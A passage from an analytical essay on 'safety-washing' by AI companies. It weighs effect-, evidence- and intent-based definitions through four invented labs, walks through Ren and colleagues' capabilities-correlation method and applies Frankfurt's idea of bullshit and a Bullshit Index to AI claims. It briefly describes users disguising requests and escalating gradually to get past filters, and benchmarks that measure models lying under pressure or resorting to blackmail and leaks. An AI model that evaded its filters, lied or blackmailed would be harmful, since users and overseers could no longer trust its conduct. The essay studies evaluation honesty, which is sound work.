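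A better reply is that a critic needs to know only that a gap exists, not how large it is. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes "marginal" claims, which a developer can make in a safety case when nobody can quantify absolute safety. For example, a developer might claim that a system is at least as safe as the previous version on relevant misuse benchmarks. If the new version scores clearly worse on those benchmarks, the claim is false, and the critic has found a gap without measuring the risk of either version.

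Comparisons depend on the quality of the tests, though. Anthropic made this point about its own announcements in a post that Ryan describes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations, and "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". A model that refuses every question about suicide could score well on a test that counts refusals, while failing to direct people in crisis to human help. Results can also change with small design choices, such as whether a question is multiple-choice. Anthropic's older post *Evaluating AI systems* had already described many evaluation suites as limited indicators of capability or safety.

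Several of the twelve developers in the 2025 study of safety frameworks measure risk relative to competitors. The researchers warned that this could let the industry lower its standards together. Every company could then truthfully claim to be as safe as its rivals while all of them became more dangerous.

The objection therefore holds for sweeping claims, such as that a company's research makes catastrophe less likely. Nobody can calculate the gap there, although Ren and colleagues' study of safety benchmarks tries to measure one part of it. The objection does not hold for narrow claims about filters, error rates or successive versions of a product. It also does little to help the companies, because a company that cannot measure how far its research reduces the risk of catastrophe has little basis for announcing a large reduction.

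### Safety from what?

Measuring the gap between claim and result also assumes that the company and its audience mean the same thing by "safety". Fearnley and Habli argue that the word has undergone "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. They start from safety science, the engineering tradition behind standards for cars and industrial equipment, which defines a safe system as one without unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. In discussions of AI, the word has come to cover other kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder harms, such as damage to emotional wellbeing. They take no position on whether this is progress overall.

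As a result, the same announcement can have a gap for one reader and none for another. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to make fewer hateful remarks and announces that the chatbot is now much safer. A reader worried about abuse gets what the company promised, but a reader worried about losing control of advanced AI may get nothing. Vaintrob's commenter imagined a researcher in this position, who finds the arguments about extinction flimsy and works on near-term harms from AI. The commenter said this researcher is literally making AI safer but could be accused of safety-washing if he called his work AI safety.

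Even the filters of the four invented labs are hard to classify. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) proposes reserving "safety" for unintentional failures and "security" for deliberate attacks. Under these definitions, a filter against people who want help with a crime is mostly a security measure. But the International AI Safety Report, which the paper cites, treats malicious use as part of safety.

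The remedy is to calculate the gap for one named risk at a time. A critic can then say that the hate-speech training has no gap for abuse but a large one for loss of control, and an opponent can check each claim. Fearnley and Habli expect the wider concept of safety to push developers in the same direction, because the more harms "safety" covers, the more a safety case has to specify which ones it addresses. If a company names no risk, the critic has to judge what its audience would take it to mean. A company that is vague in order to benefit from the broader reading has little reason to complain about being held to it, and Koch and Denner list vague information among the ways greenwashing arises. But if a company has said plainly which risk it means, a critic who thinks another risk is more important disagrees with its priorities and has not found a claim gap.

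### Honest failure, luck and hindsight

Lab C is the standard counterexample to the effect-based definition, because its staff made an honest mistake. Defenders can answer that people who apply the definition are describing a claim, not accusing anyone. When a carmaker recalls a model with faulty brakes, it admits a defect, and nobody infers that its engineers wanted crashes. That answer would be enough if critics used only the term "claim gap", but "safety-washing" sounds like an accusation.

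The problem is worse for research, because most projects have a real chance of failing. Suppose a lab announces ten projects and correctly says that each has a 1 in 10 chance of preventing 100 accidents a year. Each announcement signals 10 prevented accidents on average. One project succeeds and prevents 100, and the other nine prevent none. The lab signalled 100 in total and delivered 100, so its forecasts were accurate. Yet the formula gives each of the nine failures a gap of 10, which counts as safety-washing, and gives the success a gap of −90. Under this rule, a lab could avoid the charge only by never announcing anything uncertain.

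A defender might say that the lab promised only a chance and delivered it. That is the right response, but it changes the definition to compare the claim with what the lab had reason to expect, rather than with the result.

The gap also depends on when the filter is measured. A filter may block 99 of 100 requests on the day of the announcement but only 60 three months later, after users find a new way to disguise what they want. Judged by the later results, the lab's claim has a gap of 39, though it was true when published. Measuring the filter on the day of the claim solves this problem. But Lab C would still have a gap, because its filter blocked only 60 from the start, and Lab D would still have none, because its invented figure happened to be right that day.

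### Judging a claim by the evidence at the time

The repaired version of the definition replaces the result with the evidence. Work is safety-washing if it signals more risk reduction than the speaker's *substantiation* supported, meaning the evidence the speaker held when making the claim. Advertising law asks a similar question. The subtraction becomes:

Unsupported claim = risk reduction signalled − risk reduction the evidence supported at the time

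The two versions give different verdicts on Labs C and D.

| Lab | Evidence on the day | What the evidence supported | Verdict by result | Verdict by evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A sound test | 60 | Yes, gap of 39 | Yes, 39 points unsupported |
| B | None | No figure at all | Yes, gap of 39 | Yes, the whole figure unsupported |
| C | A flawed test that gave 99 | 99 if the flaw was hard to see, less if it was obvious | Yes, gap of 39 | No if the flaw was hard to see, yes if it was obvious |
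| D | None | No figure at all | No, gap of 0 | Yes, the whole figure unsupported |

Under the repaired definition, luck no longer clears Lab D, and Lab C may be innocent. The verdict on Lab C depends on what a competent tester would have concluded from the same results. If Lab C used only bluntly worded requests, its test supported only the claim that the filter blocks 99 of every 100 blunt requests, and the lab overclaimed by leaving out the word "blunt". Developers now know that real users are subtler. Anthropic warned in a post on evaluations that people extract harmful information through gradual escalation, so a model may handle the first message well and fail by the fifth. A lab that tests only single blunt questions today can hardly call the problem unforeseeable. But if real users had switched to a previously unknown way of disguising requests just after a careful test, the lab's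 claim would have been reasonable and the definition would clear it.

The size of a test matters too. If a lab's filter blocks 99 of 100 realistic test requests, its true block rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 94.5 to nearly 100 percent. The lab can report the result and the size of the test without overclaiming, but the test doesn't support a flat promise of 99 percent.

The repair also deals with research and empty promises. The lab with ten projects claimed no more than its evidence supported, so its nine failures do not count against it. A company that advertises outside testing as a protection needs some evidence that such testing protects people. Without that evidence, it can still say that it has its models tested. A company gains nothing by refusing to test, because it cannot support any figure without evidence.

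However, the repaired definition requires a judgement about competence that the original does not, because it needs a standard for what a careful lab would have noticed. Critics and companies will dispute that standard. The repaired definition may also clear a lab whose users remain exposed, as Lab C's do. Once the lab learns of the error, though, repeating the old claim is a new claim, which the lab must support with what it now knows.

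The repaired definition also depends on evidence that a company may keep private, so outsiders cannot test it. But when a company publishes its evidence, an outsider can compare it with the company's claim without knowing the true level of risk. The LessWrong post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* made this comparison for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which had published tests of dangerous capabilities to show that their models were safe enough. The models' results often looked strong, which is a reason for concern in such tests, and the companies usually did not explain why the results indicated safety, especially for biological threats. The finding doesn't establish that the models were dangerous or that the companies lacked better evidence. A company with such evidence can answer the criticism by publishing it.

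## Measuring the gap with benchmark correlations

When a company reports that its new model scores higher on a safety test than its last one, some of the gain may come from the new model being better at tests in general. Nobody can calculate how much a research programme lowers the chance of a catastrophe, but anyone with enough test scores can check whether safety scores rise with general ability. In 2024, Ren and colleagues checked this for dozens of safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. For each benchmark they measured how closely models' scores follow the models' general ability, and called the result the benchmark's *capabilities correlation*. If it is high, a company can raise its safety score just by building a more capable model, then advertise the increase as safety progress without having done any safety work.

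### How the test works

Ren and colleagues start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark of general ability, such as mathematics or common-sense reasoning. They standardise each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't swamp the others. They then find the *first principal component*, the weighted combination of the columns on which the models differ most. If B is the standardised table and PC₁ the list of weights, then

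Capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

Finally, they rank the models once by capabilities score and once by score on a safety benchmark, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues report correlations as percentages, so 0.9 appears as 90 percent.

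Here is an invented example with five models, two ability tests and two safety benchmarks. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals.

| Model | Maths test | Knowledge test | Capabilities score | Truthfulness quiz | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 | −2.0 | 30 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | −0.5 | 45 | 80 |
| 3 | 40 | 65 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 50 | 55 | 0.0 | 55 | 70 |
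| 5 | 60 | 70 | 2.0 | 70 | 65 |

Model 4 is 0.71 standard deviations above the mean in maths and 0.71 below it in knowledge. When there are only two ability tests and their scores rise together, the first principal component always weights them equally, so Model 4's two results cancel and its capabilities score is 0. Model 5 is 1.41 standard deviations above the mean on both tests and scores 2.0. The component captures 85 percent of the variation in the two tests.

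With five models, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/120, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. From highest to lowest score, the models rank 5, 3, 4, 2, 1 on capabilities and 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 on the truthfulness quiz. Only Models 3 and 4 swap adjacent ranks, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 90 percent. The order on jailbreak resistance is 2, 4, 5, 1, 3, so Σd² is 24 and its correlation with capabilities is −20 percent. A developer who trained a larger model could expect a better quiz score without trying for one, but not better jailbreak resistance.

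### The results from 2024

Ren and colleagues ran this analysis separately on 27 base models, which are trained only to continue text, and 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. Their capabilities score, built from twelve ability benchmarks, explained 78.3 percent of the variance in those benchmarks for base models and 70.8 percent for chat models. They also correlated safety scores with the computing power used to train each model and found mostly similar results.

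They offered two comparisons for judging whether a correlation is high. Scores on the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams designed to measure much the same thing, have a correlation of 81.5 percent. Pairs of ability benchmarks for chat models have an average correlation of 67.5 percent. They treated correlations under 40 percent as low.

The table gives some of their results for chat models. They reversed the scoring where necessary, so a higher score always means a safer model.

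| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer, as graded by an AI model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against an anonymous rival model | 62.1% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests | −31.4% |
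| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues call Chatbot Arena's correlation high, although it is below the 67.5 percent average for pairs of ability benchmarks. A better comparison is with the twelve ability benchmarks' correlations with the capabilities score. Eleven of these are between 80.2 and 89.7 percent, and the twelfth, for a set of competition maths problems, is 61.5 percent. By that standard, TruthfulQA is hard to distinguish from an ability test, MT-Bench comes close, and Chatbot Arena is borderline.

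Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with models' general ability, and benchmarks within the same subject area could differ. In ethics, models' knowledge of moral norms improved with ability, but their conduct did not. Older adversarial tests, which trick models with altered or unusually hard text, mostly tracked ability, but jailbreak tests did not. Ren and colleagues conclude that people need measurements to tell which safety problems larger models will solve, because they cannot work it out by argument.

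The choice of calibration measure sometimes determines the result. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy, while another, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1 percent. The Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers the model gets right at a given confidence. Suppose one model is always 70 percent confident and right 70 percent of the time, and another is always 95 percent confident and right 95 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second term is 0.21 for the first model and about 0.05 for the second, so the more accurate model gets a lower, and therefore better, Brier score. A developer who reported the Brier score could present better accuracy as better calibration.

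### Misrepresented or misconstrued

Ren and colleagues use "misrepresented" in their abstract and "misconstrued" in their introduction, which leaves open whether safetywashing requires someone to mislead. Later they write that people can exploit the vagueness of "AI safety" to present capability gains as safety advances "intentionally or not". The abstract of the conference version uses neither "misrepresented" nor "misconstrued" and mentions only correlations with model scale.

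The test gives the same correlation for the same scores, whatever anyone at the companies believed. Ren and colleagues are also neutral about motive in their one example of a named company. They say Google DeepMind made a mistake by reporting scores on the second part of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, as a safety metric. The first part of BBQ asks about ambiguous situations in which the right answer is that nobody can tell, and the second part supplies the missing facts. BBQ includes the second part for contrast. It is close to ordinary reading comprehension, and its capabilities correlation is 76.8 percent.

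### What a correlation leaves open

A benchmark's correlation doesn't show whether a company is deceiving anyone. A test with a correlation of 90 percent misleads people only when someone cites it as evidence of safety, and a company can lie about a test with a correlation of zero. For example, Lab A's lie about its filter concerned something close to jailbreak resistance, one of the areas that did well in the 2024 results, so the correlation would not have revealed the lie.

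A low correlation does not make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that awarded points by coin toss would have a correlation with ability of around zero. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless has a correlation of only 16 percent with general knowledge, but a model that called every record harmless would get a perfect score on that measure. R-Judge's headline score has the opposite flaw, since answering "unsafe" every time earns 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models.

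The work can still be useful when the correlation is high, because capability may reduce some risks. A medical chatbot that gives fewer false answers is safer for patients, even if it improved only because its maker trained a larger model. If the maker claims only that the chatbot makes fewer errors, there is no claim gap. Ren and colleagues apply a stricter standard. They recommend that developers claim improved safety only if they have made "differential progress", meaning that safety improved by more than it would have from general ability alone. They argue that the same growth in ability makes other risks worse, as the weapons-knowledge results show. That is a good reason not to call a larger model safer overall, but a weak objection to a company that names the risk it has reduced.

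The correlation also doesn't measure how much of a gain comes from ability. Suppose a company releases a Model 6 with a capabilities score of 3.0 and a quiz score of 79, and presents the nine-point gain over Model 5 as safety progress. A straight line fitted to the first five models rises by 9.7 quiz points for each point of capability and predicts 79 for Model 6, so ability alone could account for the whole gain. If Model 6 had scored 85, safety work or luck would have to explain the other six points. This calculation comes closer to measuring a claim gap than the correlation does.

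### What critics said

In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' forum post summarising their paper, one reader asked about the slope of the line, which a diagram in the paper mentions but the methods section does not. If the five quiz scores in the example had been 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54 in the same order, the correlation would still be 90 percent, but nobody would advertise such small improvements. The commenter suggested that a benchmark lends itself to safetywashing only if its score rises a lot with ability. One of the researchers replied that they had chosen correlations mainly to have a standard measure, and agreed that the spread of scores matters.

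A more serious objection, from another commenter, was that newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety work, so a correlation between safety and ability may only reflect how AI happened to develop. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by adding models with extra safety training to the sample. The researcher who answered agreed that the correlations do not show causation and may not persist in more capable models or under new safety techniques. He thought the method made most sense for models built with similar techniques.

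This concession means that successful safety work could make a benchmark look like a tool for safetywashing. According to the post, researchers should ideally find training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. If developers found one that made larger models reliably better at resisting jailbreaks, and all of them adopted it, the capabilities correlation of jailbreak benchmarks would rise. A critic therefore cannot tell from a high correlation alone whether scores rise with scale because the benchmark measures ability or because developers have learned to make capable models safe.

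The study's choice of benchmarks is also open to question. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had a correlation of 77.7 percent. Ren and colleagues included it because researchers use it to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Such experiments need questions that are hard for the supervisor, and GPQA's creators offered it for that purpose. Better models answer more of the questions, as expected, but this doesn't show that a method for supervising them is worthless. Ren and colleagues can defend the narrower point that a higher GPQA score is no evidence of better supervision.

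### Newer models

The 2024 figures are out of date because they describe openly available models, such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen-1.5, that newer models have long since surpassed. Eight of the 26 chat models were different sizes of Qwen-1.5, so the sample was less varied than the number of models suggests.

The largest later check supports the general finding. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of the benchmarks, after dropping those that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with ability benchmarks than with other benchmarks on the same subject. The pattern held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after. Tests of refusal were an exception, as were tests of over-refusal,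 which penalise models for turning down harmless requests.

For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with ability was strongly negative. Desai and colleagues treat a strong correlation in either direction as a sign that a benchmark may be measuring ability. Ren and colleagues regard benchmarks with negative correlations as mostly safe from safetywashing, since a company cannot raise its score by scaling up. The two views are compatible, because a benchmark can measure ability even if a company can't benefit from citing it.

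Desai and colleagues also found a weakness in the correlation method. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted a higher correlation about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. All twelve ability benchmarks in the 2024 study had fixed right answers, so part of TruthfulQA's 81.2 percent correlation may come from its multiple-choice format. Ren and colleagues' appendix has some evidence for this. When chat models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA, the correlation was 72.9 percent if the answers had to be both true and informative, and 32.8 percent if they only had to be true.

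Correlations from small samples are unstable. In Wang and colleagues' study of models from 2024 and 2025, the correlation for R-Judge fell from 85 percent across nine models to 16 percent when they tested more models. Their correlation between ability and refraining from blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios was −44 percent across 21 models and −16 percent across 40.

Several newer benchmarks separate safety from ability, either by design or in their results. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty apart from accuracy, as the forum post advised. Each model first answers a neutral question about what is true, then answers again under pressure to say otherwise. The second answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts the first. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3 percent with accuracy and −59.9 percent with honesty. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which scores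 models' tendency towards risky conduct in areas such as cybersecurity, safety had a correlation of only about 10 percent with rank on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. *PropensityBench* uses LMArena as a measure of general ability, although Ren and colleagues had listed it as a safety benchmark a year earlier. LMArena's link to ability has not weakened. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI prices, LMArena rank had a correlation of 70 percent with a different capability measure across 69 models, with the sign flipped because the best model has rank one.

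There is less evidence on the most recent models. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about human rights, the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. A comparison of two models proves little, but this one fits the older finding that some kinds of safety do not improve with scale.

Desai and colleagues found that, in models released since 2024, accuracy on BBQ still tracks reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracks other tests of bias. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model, so readers may mistake better reasoning for less prejudice.

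## Indifference to truth as a middle category

Lab B had never tested its filter and published the figure of 99 because it sounded good. In *On bullshit*, Frankfurt (1988) calls this kind of talk bullshit, his word for statements that people present as fact without caring whether they are true.

### How bullshit differs from lying

A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it. To publish 99 as a lie, Lab A's managers need some idea of the real figure, and they have to make the lie fit other facts readers may know, such as customer complaints. A bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose and cares about the facts only if they might get him caught. Both pretend to be trying to tell the truth, but the liar hides that he wants people to believe something he thinks is false, while the bullshitter hides that he doesn't care whether it is true.

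One of Frankfurt's examples is a Fourth of July speaker who calls the country blessed and its founders divinely guided. He wants the audience to think of him as a patriot, and he isn't trying to give anyone false beliefs about American history. A company's statement that it is deeply committed to safety is similar if the people who wrote it cared only about how the company would look.

Frankfurt also retells a story from Fania Pascal, who knew Ludwig Wittgenstein. After an operation on her tonsils, she told him that she felt like a run-over dog. He replied in disgust that she didn't know how a run-over dog feels. Frankfurt finds the reaction absurdly intolerant, but he thinks it identifies a real fault. Pascal knew only that she felt bad, and she described the feeling more specifically than she had any basis for. Lab B could reasonably have said that its filter was meant to stop harmful requests,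 but "99 of every 100" implies that somebody counted.

This is different from a careless slip. A copywriter who types 99 when the test report says 66 was trying to pass on the measured figure, but Lab B's copywriter wasn't trying to pass on any measurement. Bullshit can also be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing but is still fake because of how it was made.

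### The verdict on Lab B

Lab B is not safety-washing under the strict intent-based definition. It is under the plain effect-based definition, but only because of the same gap of 39 found at the honest Lab C. If Lab B's filter had happened to block 99, the lab would not be safety-washing under that definition either, even though it would have behaved the same way and published a number that was not based on the filter.

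The repaired effect-based definition, which compares a claim with the evidence the speaker held, does better, because Lab B held none. But it can fail to cover indifference when a company happens to have evidence. If Lab B's engineers had run a sound test that gave 99, and the copywriter had made up the same number without ever speaking to them, the company would have held evidence for its claim. The claim would then not count as safety-washing under the repaired definition. Yet readers would have no reason to trust the next announcement, because the copywriter would have written 99 whatever the engineers had found.

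Frankfurt's account fits the copywriter at Lab B, who knew that she had no source for the figure, better than it fits managers who approved the figure because they assumed that someone had checked it. Those managers were careless, which is a different fault from indifference to truth.

It is also unclear whether indifference must come with a hidden motive to count as safety-washing. In an article on ChatGPT, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) distinguished two kinds of bullshit (described in *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Hard bullshit is meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's motives, while soft bullshit is indifference to truth without a hidden agenda. Frankfurt's bullshitter is the hard kind, since he disguises what he is up to. Lab B's copywriter produced hard bullshit if she invented the number to impress investors and passed it off as a measurement,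 and soft bullshit if she filled a blank in a template without thinking about what readers would make of it. A definition of safety-washing that required hard bullshit would again oblige critics to prove a hidden purpose. Soft bullshit should be enough, because anyone who publishes a safety figure ought to care whether it is right.

Indifference can't be the whole definition, though. Lab A's managers know the truth and work around it, so requiring indifference would exclude the most obvious offender of the four. Lab D is a mixed case, since it lies when it presents its filter as effective and is indifferent only about which high number to print. The natural remedy is to count a safety claim as safety-washing if someone makes it either to deceive or without caring whether it is true. This definition includes Labs A, B and D but not Lab C. It also fits the argument that safety-washing should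 involve some fault, though not necessarily deceit, and resembles the legal rule that treats recklessness as fraud.

### Is indifference worse than lying?

Frankfurt thinks that bullshit is "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are". Honest people and liars both pay attention to the facts, whether to report them or to hide them. A bullshitter ignores the facts, and Frankfurt argues that someone who does this often enough may lose the habit of attending to them. If Lab A's managers decide to be honest, they can look up the figure of 60. Lab B's managers would have to start asking where their numbers come from and then build a test.

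Frankfurt also thinks that people can't avoid bullshit when they have to talk about something they don't understand. AI companies are close to this position when legislators ask how likely an advanced system is to escape human control, because nobody can measure the chance. They can still honestly say that they don't know, but a company that expects its rivals to sound confident may be reluctant to.

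Frankfurt's ranking is questionable as a judgment about harm. Labs A and B expose their users to the same danger, but Lab A does so knowingly, which most people would think worse. A liar also lies about subjects where the truth would hurt him, whereas a figure made up without checking is sometimes right. Frankfurt is concerned with what indifference does to a speaker over time, but he gives no evidence of how quickly or how often speakers lose the habit of checking.

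In *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, Cova (2024) gives another explanation of the damage. He argues that bullshit is attractive only as long as nobody looks at it closely, so people who enjoy it have a reason not to look. That reason doesn't depend on the speaker's state of mind. A school that is relieved to hear that a chatbot's filter blocks 99% of harmful requests may prefer not to pay for its own test, whether the figure came from a liar, a bullshitter or an honest tester who made a mistake.

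### Bullshitters who care about truth

The philosopher Thomas Carson denies that indifference to truth is essential to bullshit. In one of his examples, which Cova discusses, someone asks a politician whether she would nominate Supreme Court judges who support abortion rights. She opposes abortion but doesn't want to lose votes. She replies that many factors matter, that the court is a venerable institution and that she would choose people with outstanding legal minds. She avoids saying anything false because she fears being caught, but most listeners would still call the answer bullshit.

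AI companies have the same option. When asked whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, a spokesperson might say that biological risk is a complex field, that the company consults leading experts and that safety informs every release. If lawyers have checked each sentence, the company is not indifferent to whether they are true.

Andreas Stokke and Don Fallis tried to keep Frankfurt's idea while allowing for such cases. In their account, the speaker is indifferent toward the question under discussion rather than toward the particular sentence she utters. According to their 2017 definition, which Cova quotes, someone bullshits if she offers an answer to a question without being concerned whether her evidence suggests that the answer is true or false. Carson's politician qualifies because she doesn't care about giving the voter a true answer or a false one. *Bullshitters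 and Ordinary Liars* (Stokke and Fallis 2025) calls the general phenomenon "alethic indifference", from the Greek word for truth.

Cova replies with cases in which the speaker does answer the question. A restaurant that offers a "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree" is telling customers that they will get fish and potatoes, and it would not use those words for a venison dish. Job applicants do the same when they describe two months of typing survey results into a spreadsheet as responsibility for "data management, integration and integrity". A company that describes a routine software update as a new layer of its safety architecture is doing something similar. The claim is accurate if a reader decodes it, but it makes the update sound like much more than it is.

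These writers may value truth only as a means to avoid trouble, but Cova points out that counting this as bullshitting would make too many people bullshitters. A scientist who cares mostly about winning a Nobel Prize, and checks her results carefully because only true theories win, is not bullshitting when she presents them. Likewise, a company that checks its safety figures only because it fears lawsuits is not indifferent to their truth, because the figures still depend on the facts.

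The examples from Carson and Cova therefore limit what indifference can explain. Many evasive or inflated safety statements come from people who pay close attention to the truth, and a critic would be wrong to accuse them of not caring about it. If they intend to leave readers with a false impression, their statements fall under the intent-based definition, which includes true but misleading statements. Otherwise, the critic has to object to the statement itself.

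### Faults in the text instead of the speaker

In *Deeper into Bullshit*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen first meant to criticise Frankfurt's account, but concluded that he and Frankfurt were interested in different things. Frankfurt defines bullshit by the activity that produces it, whereas Cohen starts with the product, especially in academic writing, and allows that an honest person can produce it. For example, a student who sincerely cares about truth may still utter bullshit by believing and repeating an obscure theorist's doctrine.

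Cohen concentrates on what he calls unclarifiable unclarity. A text has this fault if it is obscure and any attempt to clarify it produces something that no longer looks like a version of the original. He suggests testing a statement by adding or removing a "not". If the result is just as plausible, the statement was unclear. For example, few readers would find "We see safety as a destination, not a journey" any harder to believe than "We see safety as a journey, not a destination." The test detects only some unclear statements. Cohen also mentions other faults that can make a text bullshit, such as arguments that badly neglect the evidence and speculation that nobody could ever check.

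Cohen's view resembles the effect-based definition because it ignores motive, and he gives a similar reason, that the product is visible and the process behind it isn't. He also warns against accusing innocent people of not caring about truth. But the effect-based definition compares what a claim signals with what happens in the world, while Cohen looks at the text. Lab B's sentence is clear, and adding "not" to it would reverse a reader's opinion of the filter. None of the four labs has produced unclarifiable text. But the sentence about the journey may have no calculable claim gap, because it doesn't signal any definite amount of protection. Cohen's view is better described as text-based, and it is most useful for statements too vague for the effect-based definition.

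Cova's own account is also based on the product, and it comes closer to the effect-based definition. On his view, a claim is bullshit if it appears to make an interesting contribution to some inquiry but a "minimally competent inquirer" would find on closer inspection that it contributes much less. Such a person needs only basic knowledge of the subject, elementary logic and the willingness to look up easily available facts. A bold hypothesis that takes a colleague years to disprove therefore doesn't count as bullshit.

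Lab B's claim fails this standard however closely the inspector looks, but the verdicts on Labs C and D depend on what she does. If she sends the filter a batch of requests, the claims of Labs A, B and C fail and Lab D's passes, which matches the plain effect-based verdicts. If she only asks to see the test behind the figure, Labs B and D have nothing to show, and Lab C passes unless the flaw in its test is obvious. These results match the repaired definition.

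### Looking for traces of indifference

Indifference might be easier to show than deceit. A critic who says Lab A lied needs evidence that someone there knew or believed the real figure was lower. To show that Lab B didn't care, she may only need to ask when it tested the filter, on which requests, and with what result. If the lab can't answer, nobody there had evidence for choosing 99.

A company can also reveal indifference by making claims that could not turn out wrong. A critic can ask which test result would lead the company to withdraw its claim. A lab that says it puts safety at the heart of everything probably can't name one, whereas a lab that says its filter blocks 99% of requests in a named test can.

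A third sign of indifference is wording that stays the same while the evidence changes. If a company calls each new model its safest yet, even when some did worse than their predecessors on its own tests, then its test results evidently do not determine the wording. Outsiders can check this by comparing old announcements with published results, much as researchers have compared successive versions of companies' safety frameworks.

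Indifference is also easier than deceit to attribute to a company as a whole. A company can publish an unchecked number even if no employee is indifferent to its accuracy, for example when the writer assumes that an engineer will check it and the engineer never sees it. Critics can show that a company has no procedure for catching false figures by describing how it approves announcements, without a theory of corporate intention.

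These signs are less reliable than they look, because honest companies can show them too. A team of three people may have built a useful filter and have no money for a proper test, so critics can't conclude much from a missing test until they look at the claim. If the team writes that the filter seems to catch most of what they have tried and that they haven't measured it, they have shown concern for the truth. Lack of money doesn't excuse publishing an exact percentage, though the team may sincerely believe the number because of a few impressions. The philosopher Victor Moberger calls this fault a lack of conscientiousness: a person cares whether a statement is true but doesn't do what is needed to find out. Believers in astrology are often like this, and so is Lab C if it ignored an obvious flaw in its test.

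Cova doubts that critics can recognise a lack of conscientiousness from the claim alone. He imagines a man who believes whatever he sees in television documentaries. After watching one, the man claims that homeopathy cures cancer. In a parallel case, he watches a different one and claims that homeopathy doesn't work. He checks equally little in both cases, but people would call only the false claim bullshit. Similarly, a lab that copies a supplier's figure without checking it will look careless only if the figure is wrong.

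An indifferent company can also leave the traces of a careful one. Frankfurt remarks that advertising and public relations employ highly skilled people who use market research and opinion polls to get every word exactly right. A company can commission safety tests for the same purpose and never let the results affect what it says. Liars can leave all three traces too. Lab A will refuse to discuss its test, may prefer claims that nobody can refute, and will keep its wording when the results get worse. The traces can show that a claim doesn't depend on evidence, but not whether the speaker was indifferent or deceitful.

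### The Bullshit Index

For language models, Liang and colleagues turned the idea of claims that don't depend on evidence into a number. They needed two quantities for each statement. One is the model's "belief" p, between 0 and 1, which they obtained by putting a multiple-choice question to the model and reading off the probability it assigned to the answer. The other is the explicit claim y, which is 1 if the model's reply presents the statement as true and 0 if the reply presents it as false. Whether a language model has beliefs is controversial, and Liang and colleagues mean only the estimate that can be read from the model. The Bullshit Index is

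BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief for statements claimed as true, μ₀ the average for statements claimed as false, σ the standard deviation of all the beliefs, q the share of statements claimed as true, and r the correlation between belief and claim. The index rises from 0 toward 1 as claims depend less closely on beliefs.

In this invented example, three speakers each respond to the same eight statements, and all three have the same beliefs.

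| Belief that the statement is true | Honest speaker | Systematic liar | Indifferent speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | True | False | True |
| 0.9 | True | False | False |
| 0.8 | True | False | False |
| 0.7 | True | False | True |
| 0.3 | False | True | True |
| 0.2 | False | True | False |
| 0.1 | False | True | True |
| 0.1 | False | True | False |
| **Correlation r** | **0.97** | **−0.97** | **0** |
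| **Bullshit Index** | **0.03** | **0.03** | **1** |

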